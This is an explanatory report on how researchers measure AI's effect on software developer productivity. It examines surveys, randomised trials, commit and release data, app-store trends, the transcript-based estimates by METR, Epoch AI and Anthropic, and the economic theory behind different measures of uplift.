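Surveys may also track changes better than levels. The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the growth from 1.3 to 2 is accurate even though both numbers are too high. But respondents gave all three answers at once, so the estimated growth also depends on how well they remembered the previous year. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would remove that problem and test their forecasts.

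A fixed discount can't correct survey answers. Developers in METR's first trial believed their speed multiplier was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so their estimate was 1.49 times the measured value. Dividing the survey's median speed multiplier of 3 by 1.49 gives about 2. But the programmers who wrote the HTTP server underestimated their gain, so the same method would have made their estimate less accurate. METR knows of only one field experiment, its own, that both measured the effect and asked participants to estimate it.

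### Asking better questions

A question such as "How much faster are you with AI?" doesn't specify the comparison. Respondents might think of the tasks they would have done without AI, or of the tasks they actually did, some of which were worth doing only because AI made them quick. METR therefore recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking about value instead of speed. However, value is harder to think about, and many respondents complained that the survey was tiring, so METR would also shorten it.

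METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value a company's employees produce with AI. These observers can compare many workers and may be less influenced by how pleasant a tool is to use. But managers see less of the daily work, and those who chose to buy the tool may want to believe it was worth the money.

METR thinks surveys could produce useful evidence if researchers combined careful questions with studies of how people spend their time. A time log would record waiting and checking that people might otherwise forget, but it still wouldn't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

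Researchers could measure the error in people's guesses by running a small trial alongside a large survey. Some respondents would do a few randomly chosen tasks without AI, then estimate how much AI speeds them up on similar work. Researchers could then use the gap between these estimates and the measured effect to adjust the answers of similar respondents. The correction would apply only to people willing to do some work without AI, and researchers would have to measure it again as the tools changed.

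## Measuring output: time, code, quality and finished products

Records of what developers produce don't depend on anyone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. But the estimated uplift depends heavily on what researchers count. Developers write lines of code, save them in commits, submit the commits as pull requests, and later publish a release, a version of the software that other people can install. AI can multiply the amount of code without much effect on how much software people release or use.

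### Lines of code

AI often writes more code than a person would for the same job, so lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it, depending on the estimate, although the difference could be due to chance. AI also made tasks take 19% longer. Dividing the two ratios by 1.19 gives between 3% and 116% more lines per hour with AI, so a company that counted lines would have seen a gain despite the slowdown.

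Extra lines of code can be useful if they test the software or handle rare errors, but they can also duplicate code the project already has, and someone will have to read and maintain them. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found in developers' activity logs that the amount of code AI users wrote grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. The AI users may have got more done, or they may have written longer code for the same work. The growth in code volume at AI companies such as Anthropic is ambiguous for the same reason.

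### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates AI's effect at each stage of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work alone and then submit a pull request.

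The table shows the average change in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool, and how AI could raise that measure without increasing the amount of useful work done.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | Longer code for the same function |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | Unnecessary edits elsewhere in the project |
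| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | Saving work more often |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | Splitting one change into several |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | Starting projects and abandoning them |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | Publishing smaller updates |

The paper's headline figures, about 180% more commits and 30% more releases, add up effects estimated on different groups of developers. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The total for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, the increase in commits is 145%, still far larger than the 30% increase in releases.

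Developers choose when to adopt a tool, often at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter's output with that of a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, measured exactly one year earlier. Many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately, a problem the older data largely avoid. However, any other difference between 2024 and 2025 could affect the result.

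As a check, they applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may have caused some of this increase, so the bias from busy periods is probably below 23%, far too small to explain the 109% increase for interactive agents.

The averages give an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55% but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so total commits probably rose by much less than the 109% average.

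The release estimates cover only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool, about one in six of Claude Code's adopters. Part of the drop from commits to releases could therefore come from comparing different people, although Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among more and less active developers. The 20% figure also combines tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's adopters but hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. All of these figures come from public projects, so they exclude most commercial software.

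Demirer and colleagues consider their 36% rise in commits consistent with the 26% rise in pull requests in the company trials of Copilot. But pull requests rose by only 11% in the GitHub data. The trials' confidence interval, from 6% to 46%, includes both 11% and 36%.

### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing it, combining it with other changes and deciding when the software is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor Gₛ₋₁ and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by

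Gₛ = [θ × Gₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best and give ρ = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, at the last stage, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figure for releases was 1.10. The formula also implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5% if human effort at the later stages didn't change.

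The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose two parameters to match five results. Interactive agents also increased files, commits and pull requests more than the formula predicts, and autonomous agents increased pull requests much more, presumably because agents help with more than writing code. The ceiling should rise as AI takes over more of the later stages.

Inflated counts could produce the same pattern without any human bottleneck. If most of the additional lines are padding, much of the apparent gain never existed, so it wasn't lost before release. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer code can't inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases. They also found that the average commit didn't shrink, which it would have if developers were splitting their work into more pieces. But with interactive agents, lines grew so much faster than commits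 that the average commit became roughly four times as long. If AI writes longer code, developers could put less work into each commit without reducing its number of lines.

### From releases to use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had a long decline that ended in early 2025, then recovered modestly. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

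Total use of new software did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found no increase in any store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

AI may have made it easy enough to publish apps that weren't worth building before. But people have limited time to try new apps, so downloads might have stayed flat even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. The data have no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI, and three months may be too short for a good app to find its users. App store data also leave out internal software, including the code that AI companies write for their own research.

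### A company that ordered twice as many pull requests

Output can change after AI arrives for reasons that have little to do with AI. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, report that vLLM, a program for running language models, went from 38 merged pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 in 2025 and 2026. But the number of contributors also grew by about ten every month. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that average commits in a set of open-source projects fell from 19.2 a month before the projects adopted AI to 7.7 afterwards. But projects often slow down as they age, and the change in trend was not statistically significant.

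*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used better data for separating AI's effect from other changes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much.

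Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design. The answer depends on the method:

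| Estimate | Pull requests compared with before |
|---|---|
| Raw change per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Effect at April 2026 levels of AI use, allowing for company-wide changes | 1.46 times |
| Average effect of using AI, allowing for company-wide changes | 1.22 times |
| Average effect, comparing adopters only with people yet to adopt (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46, which combines a rise of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further rise as they use it more. But developers who submit more pull requests also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output, which would make 1.46 too high.

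The lowest estimates may be too low, because they attribute none of the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to AI. Better models and automated reviewers could have raised everyone's output at once, and a comparison between colleagues can't detect that. The comparison group was also small, with only 36 developers working without AI after the last new model of the period, in February 2026. The estimates of 1.14 and 1.18 are too noisy to rule out zero with the usual 95% confidence.

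He and colleagues found little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into more pull requests. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. That growth is weak evidence against splitting, because AI's longer code could hide some of it, but the number of files per pull request didn't fall either. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, though the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

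The company's reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

Despite this, developers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers reverse a change only if someone notices a serious problem. The reversal rate doesn't capture code that works but is hard to understand, and people who read less of the code may find fewer of its faults.

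Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

### Timing work when agents run in the background

A trial that times whole tasks is less vulnerable to splitting and padding than one that counts output. But developers now often run several agents at once or do other work while an agent runs, which makes it less obvious how long a task took.

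Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With agents, she spends 10 minutes writing instructions for each task, the agent works for 90 minutes, and she spends 20 minutes checking the result. She starts the three agents one after another, checks their work in the same order, and finishes after 160 minutes.

| Measure | By hand | With agents | Apparent effect of AI |
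|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per task | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 times as fast |
| Average elapsed time per task | 120 minutes | 130 minutes | 8% slower |
| Time to finish all three | 360 minutes | 160 minutes | 2.25 times as fast |

Active time measures how much of her attention a task needs. It overstates her productivity here because she is idle for 70 of the 160 minutes. If she filled those minutes with equally productive work, her output would rise fourfold. Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for a particular bug fix, but it doesn't capture the benefit of running agents in parallel.

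Active time is also hard to record. A developer may glance at an agent every few minutes, or think about one task while typing instructions for another. In a trial that randomises tasks, she might do a no-AI task while an agent works on an AI-allowed one. If the agent keeps interrupting her, the no-AI task takes longer, which inflates the measured benefit of AI.

Output per week avoids these problems, because nobody has to divide the time between tasks. It is closest to what an employer wants to know, but researchers again have to decide what to count. They would also have to randomise people or whole weeks instead of tasks, and check that people didn't just work longer.

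At the company that set the target, monthly output doubled, but pull requests it labelled as AI-written took 22% longer from first commit to completion than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, so output per active day rose about 1.9-fold. The share of activity outside normal hours also rose, from 7% to 11%. He et al. estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain they attribute to AI.

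### Quality

Even accurate completion times can give the wrong saving if AI changes what developers include in a finished task. Suppose a feature takes 60 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, but the AI version includes tests that would have taken another 20 minutes to write by hand. The measured saving is 17%, but the same feature and tests would have taken 80 minutes by hand, so the saving on equivalent work is 37.5%. If AI instead leads a developer to skip tests or documentation that she would normally have written, the measured saving is too large.

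Becker and colleagues partly dealt with this in METR's first trial by adding the time developers spent on corrections after review. This accounts for faults that a reviewer notices and insists on fixing, but not for the extra work for people who change the code months later.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether using AI to write code makes it harder to change later. They asked volunteers, almost all professional developers, to add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. They then randomly assigned each of a new set of volunteers code from one group or the other to extend without AI.

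In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for developers who used AI, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and those developers already liked using AI. A second group of developers then added to the code. They took about as long whether it had been written with or without AI, and the quality of their additions did not differ significantly.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI assistance makes code modestly harder to maintain. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

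A modest increase in maintenance time could still cancel the time saved in writing code. If a feature takes 10 hours to write and another 20 hours to maintain over its lifetime, AI's 30.7% saving would cut writing time by about three hours, and 15% more maintenance would add about three hours back. If the standard deviation of completion times were half the average, a 15% increase would be 0.3 standard deviations, and the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

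The completion times were also imprecise. The system recorded the time from when a participant opened the task until they submitted it, but 73 of the 151 participants across both phases took breaks. The researchers replaced 67 of the recorded times with participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour, and discarded 11 others longer than 16 hours.

The study took place between October 2024 and January 2025, before most developers used agents. It also tested a single round of changes to a small application. A project where agents write most of the code for years could accumulate duplicated or poorly understood code that no single change would reveal.

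### Comparing studies that measure different things

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or of related outcomes such as satisfaction. A typical study used only five.

Studies that appear to measure the same outcome often measure different ones. Some timed tasks, while others asked developers to rate their speed on a scale or interviewed them about it. Even recorded times can measure different things, such as the time until a reviewer approves a pull request or the time until someone merges it. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could usually compare only whether results were positive or negative, not their size.

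The kind of measure also affected whether AI seemed to help. In the studies that explicitly examined productivity, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. In some surveys, negative effects were impossible to identify, because a developer who disagreed with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean either that AI made no difference or that it made things worse.

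These percentages give a small survey as much weight as a trial with thousands of people, and several results can come from the same study. They also combine different tools and tasks, so the gap between perceived and objective results may not be entirely due to measurement. A study could show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure by recording active time, weekly output and releases for the same developers and asking them how much AI had helped.

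## When AI changes which tasks people do

People choose different work once they have AI, so researchers would have to decide which tasks to time even if they could time every task perfectly and agree on its quality. For example, an analyst might use AI to make an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her a week by hand. AI has saved her nearly a week if she would otherwise have built the chart herself, but no time if she would have done without it.

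Some evidence suggests that AI changes which tasks people do. One study reviewed in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* found that developers with access to GitHub Copilot shifted their effort towards coding and away from project management. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research in which about 8% of chatbot users in Denmark said that AI had given them entirely new tasks. The share was 17% where employers actively promoted AI. These users' jobs may have been changing anyway.

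### Three measures of uplift

In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes the tasks people would do in a typical day before AI is available ("old tasks") from those they do once it is ("new tasks"). The new tasks include any that people still do by hand. This gives three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the new tasks.
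- **Value uplift** is the value of what someone produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce in the same hours without it, if they choose their tasks freely in both cases.

METR illustrates them with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, but AI speeds up pull requests. The value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so she needs some of each. Her best plan is to spend half the day on each kind of task, however much AI speeds up pull requests.

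| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request | 1 without AI, 0.5 with it | 5 without AI, 1 with it |
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 (+33%) | 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67 (+67%) |
| Value uplift | √32 ÷ √16 = 1.41 (+41%) | √16 ÷ √3.2 = 2.24 (+124%) |
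| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.50 (+50%) | 24 ÷ 8 = 3.00 (+200%) |

When AI doubles the developer's speed on pull requests, the three measures give similar gains, so confusing them would do little harm. When AI makes her five times as fast, the highest gain is three times the lowest.

### Why value uplift lies between the other two

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the conditions under which value uplift can't be lower than uplift on old tasks or higher than uplift on new tasks. Suppose someone has T hours. Task j takes aⱼ hours without AI and bⱼ hours with it. She does xⱼ of it before AI and yⱼ of it afterwards, and u is the value of everything she does. The three measures are then

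uplift on old tasks: O = T ÷ Σ bⱼxⱼ

uplift on new tasks: N = Σ aⱼyⱼ ÷ T

value uplift: V = u(y) ÷ u(x)

With AI, the old tasks take only T ÷ O hours, so she could do O times as much of each in her T hours. If doing O times as much of everything is worth O times as much, this plan would multiply the value of her work by O. She is free to choose this plan, so whatever she chooses instead must be worth at least as much, and value uplift is at least O.

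Without AI, the new tasks would take N × T hours, so in T hours she could have done only 1/N of each, which would have been worth u(y) ÷ N. She could have chosen this before AI but preferred the old tasks, so u(x) must be at least u(y) ÷ N. Value uplift is therefore at most N.

Economists use the same argument for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. The Soviet economist Alexander Konüs published it in 1924. Someone whose usual shopping gets cheaper can always buy more of the same things, and may do even better by switching to whatever has fallen most in price.

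The argument depends on people choosing well. Suppose AI halves the time the engineer needs for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but she believes it helps with pull requests and spends six of her eight hours on them. She now produces four documents and six pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. Uplift on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, and value uplift is √24 ÷ √16, or 1.22, lower than both. Mistakes like this are plausible, since the developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. People may also use AI on unsuitable tasks because they want to learn how it works, or choose tasks they enjoy over tasks their employer values.

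Value must also rise in proportion to the amount of work. If a third more documents and pull requests are worth only a fifth more to the company, value uplift can fall below uplift on old tasks even when the engineer chooses her tasks perfectly. In that case, the extra time she would have needed without AI to match her new output doesn't measure how much more that output is worth.

### Cadillac tasks

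Uplift on new tasks can be much higher than value uplift when AI speeds up a task that previously took too long to be worth doing. METR calls work that people do only because of this speedup a "Cadillac task". The name comes from a draft by METR's Tom Cunningham, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, rather than one that lowers the price of all cars. Someone who then buys a Cadillac hasn't gained the full difference in price, because they would never have paid the original price.

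*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its authors began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. The apps might once have taken months, but he had hardly written any personal software before, which suggests that such software wasn't worth much to him.

METR gives a similar example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the week is 40 hours and AI changes nothing else, uplift on new tasks is (36 + 120) ÷ 40 = 3.9. Value uplift depends on the longest she would have been willing to spend on the website. If her limit was 6 hours, the website is worth 6 hours of her other work. Her week is then worth 36 + 6 = 42 hours of her old work, and value uplift is 42 ÷ 40 = 1.05. Uplift on old tasks is 1, because AI didn't speed up anything she was already doing.

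Cunningham and Whitfill express the same idea with a demand curve, which shows how much of a task someone would do depending on the time each unit takes. The gain from AI is the area under the curve between the old time per unit and the new one. Measuring uplift on new tasks assumes that every unit was worth doing even at the old time, so it can overstate the gain without limit.

People may do a lot of work with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The figure is approximate because they chose from bands 20 percentage points wide. Their examples included nice-to-have dashboards, but also tests, documentation and exploratory research. Some of this work may be very valuable. A researcher who has time to try ten approaches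 to a problem may find one that works, and the hours she would have needed to try them by hand don't measure the value of finding it.

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers say AI makes them 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. But slow adoption could also produce this gap, as could workers overestimating their own speed.

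### What each kind of trial estimates

Which measure a study estimates depends on who chose the tasks and whether they expected to have AI.

| Design | How people choose the tasks | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks in a laboratory | Researchers choose them | Time saved on those tasks only |
| Tasks listed before people adopt AI | As they would without AI | Uplift on old tasks |
| Tasks listed by AI users before randomisation | Knowing that they may or may not have AI | Usually something between uplift on old and new tasks |
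| Workers randomised, total output measured | Freely, once they know whether they have AI | Value uplift, if the output measure tracks value |
| Records of AI use | Freely, with AI | Uplift on new tasks, for the work done with AI |

In METR's 2025 trial, AI did not seem to have changed which tasks developers chose, so METR thinks time savings and value gains were roughly the same.

By the second trial, some developers told METR that they were choosing different types of task to take advantage of agents. They also knew that they might have to do without AI any task they submitted. METR therefore suspects that they chose tasks as though each would take somewhere between the time it takes with AI and the time it takes without it.

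The engineer's pull requests take five hours without AI and one hour with it, so if a coin flip decides whether she can use AI, a pull request takes three hours on average. She splits her expected time equally between pull requests and documents, which means she submits four documents for every 1.33 pull requests. Together, these take 10.67 hours without AI and 5.33 with it, so comparing total times gives an uplift of 2. That is between her uplift on old tasks (1.67) and on new tasks (3), and a little below her value uplift of 2.24.

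The close match with value uplift is partly luck. METR's analysis of log times gives every task equal weight, however long it takes, and would produce an uplift of only 1.5 from the same tasks. The engineer in the example also submits every task that is worth the average time it would take, whereas many of METR's developers withheld tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI.

Trials that randomise workers let both groups choose their tasks, so they can capture the gain from switching to different work. But the result depends on what researchers count. When AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests, she goes from four a day to eight. A company that counted only pull requests would record a 100% gain, twice her uplift on new tasks, although her work is worth only 41% more. If she instead used the time AI saved to write more documents, the same count would understate her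 gain. The 26% rise in pull requests in the company trials of Copilot could therefore be higher or lower than the value uplift.

Cunningham suggests ways to measure how much AI changes which tasks people choose. Researchers could ask developers to list the tasks they would do with AI and those they would do without it. They could also add an artificial delay, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and see which tasks people drop. Someone who drops a task because it takes five minutes longer would have gained little from doing it.

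### Estimates from records of AI use

Researchers can use transcripts of coding agent sessions to study AI use without asking anyone to stop using AI. They still need to know how long the work would have taken without it, and several groups have used AI models to estimate this.

METR did this in February 2026 with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated the month before. It used GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. METR measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It counted each period once, even if someone was supervising several agents.

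Dividing the first time by the second gave each person a ratio between 2.1 and 11.6, or roughly 1.5 to 13 after allowing for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest ratio used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day and averaged more than two main agents running at once. No one else averaged more than 1.6.

METR treats these figures as only a soft upper bound mainly because they include tasks people would not have done without AI. The model estimated how long people would have needed to do their AI-assisted work by hand, but without AI they would have done something else. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that three and a half would not have existed without AI. These made up about 47% of the model's estimate of how long that person's work would have taken by hand. If someone's measured factor is 4 and 47% of the estimated time went on work of no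 value, the factor falls to about 2.1. The extra work presumably had some value, so the true figure would be higher.

The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5. That figure applies to their mix of tasks after adopting AI. If they had also spent half their day coding before AI, the same speedup would have cut their old eight-hour day to five hours, an uplift of 1.6.

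The model's estimates were probably too high as well. They were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, but usually longer. The model's estimates were for a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner. The model also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. The bound is soft because these errors are uncertain, and because someone could gain more from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover, though METR thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

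Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could do by hand. The share was 2% a year earlier (only two of 101 days) and 1% or less in the second half of 2025. The increase in 2026 is too large to be chance, and it fits with engineers getting more help from AI.

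However, it doesn't show how much faster they were. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and nobody has checked these estimates against real completion times. If the models overestimate by a factor of two, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would really take 12. Epoch AI also used commit dates to infer when people worked, so a few days' work could appear on a single day.

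Epoch AI treats the results as only an upper bound on the time saved, for the same reason as METR. Without AI, OpenAI's engineers would have built less or built things differently. They also wouldn't have needed to write the extra lines that AI tends to add.

### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory extended this approach to the US economy. They had Claude read 100,000 Claude conversations and estimate how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. They calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted AI of this quality over ten years.

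Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for developers' own forecasts, but they were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The estimated 80% time saving is probably too high because it leaves out any work people did outside the chat, such as checking and correcting Claude's answers.

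The economy-wide estimate matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. It then weights the time savings by wages and by the share of working time each task takes up. In METR's reconstruction of the calculation, Claude is regularly used for about 11% of work and makes that work five times as fast, so the total gain is about 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18, or 1.8% a year for ten years.

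The time shares are Claude's estimates. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, object that Tamkin and McCrory checked them only for consistency between differently worded prompts. Weighting tasks by time can matter a great deal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's listed tasks, but that these take up only 16% of the working week.

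The logarithm in the formula is based on the assumption that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up, which economists describe as an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a higher elasticity, people shift time towards those tasks, and with a lower one they shift time away, because they need more of everything else to go with the extra output.

Cunningham calculates the productivity gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of someone's time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the gain is 17.5%. If the elasticity is 2, the gain is 40% when the 10% is measured before AI, but only 8.7% when it is measured afterwards, because someone who moved towards the faster tasks and now spends 10% of their time on them must have started at about 2%. Researchers who take time shares from current AI use and treat them as shares from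 before AI could therefore greatly overstate the gain.

Anthropic (2026) later varied this assumption. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in a job, the extra growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. When Anthropic adjusted the original estimate of 1.8 for conversations in which Claude failed, it fell to between 1.0 and 1.2.

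METR raises another objection, which changing the elasticity between O*NET tasks doesn't address. O*NET describes broad groups of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters", while the fivefold speedup comes from particular requests to Claude. People may have switched to the kinds of memos that Claude writes well.

Suppose an office assistant used to spend five hours a week on delicate letters that AI can't help with. She now spends four hours on letters and one hour writing summaries of reports with Claude. She never wrote these summaries before, and they would have taken five hours by hand. Her conversations with Claude therefore show a fivefold speedup, which Tamkin and McCrory's method would apply to all five hours she spends on documents. But she has only exchanged an hour of letters for summaries that she had never thought worth five hours of her time.

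METR thinks the 1.8% is more likely an overestimate, because of this switching within groups and because people bring Claude the tasks it is best at. We might otherwise expect an underestimate, since the time shares describe jobs as they were before AI.

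## Learning, newer tools and other workplaces

Even an unbiased estimate of uplift may not hold later or in other workplaces, because people get better at using AI, the tools improve, and AI helps some workers and code bases more than others.

### Learning curves

People spend time learning what a new AI tool can do, so a short trial may understate their eventual gain. Suppose AI makes a developer's tasks take 10% longer in the first month, 5% less time in the second and 20% less after that. A two-month trial would find that tasks took 2.5% longer with AI, but over the first year they would take 16% less time.

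Direct evidence of such a curve is limited. Li and colleagues cite early research in which the gains from GitHub Copilot grew over time, but developers in METR's first trial didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

The average gain among users can also rise without anyone learning, if the people who gain least stop using AI. Suppose AI raises the output of five developers by 30% and lowers that of five others by 10%, an average gain of 10%. If four of the developers whose output fell stop using it, the average gain among the remaining users is 23%. One experienced developer in *Evolving with AI* had stopped using AI and complained of time wasted "trying to craft the right prompt".

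Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people, including those who quit. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In those six months, 82% of them changed their combination of AI tools, and the average number of tools each person used rose from 1.9 to 2.9. But when they rated AI's effect on their productivity on a five-point scale, 77% gave the same rating both times, 9% gave a higher one the second time and 14% a lower one.

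The share of respondents who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Concentration was the most common complaint. Only the ratings for feedback improved.

Uplift may have changed even though the productivity ratings stayed steady. An engineer whose gain grew from 10% to 30% might answer "somewhat better" both times. Because most people changed tools, higher ratings could have come from practice or from better tools.

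Researchers could separate the effect of practice from the effect of newer tools by randomly choosing when people start using AI. In June, people who started in January would have the same tools as people who started in May, but more practice.

### How quickly results age

AI models can improve a great deal between a trial and its publication. METR (2026) reports that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026).

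If researchers publish nine months after they collect their data, the time horizon will have grown 5.7-fold in the meantime, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months. At the older rate, it would have grown 2.4-fold. Many papers take longer to appear. The last of the three company trials of Copilot ended in December 2023, and the paper that analyses them is from 2025.

Forecasts become outdated just as quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

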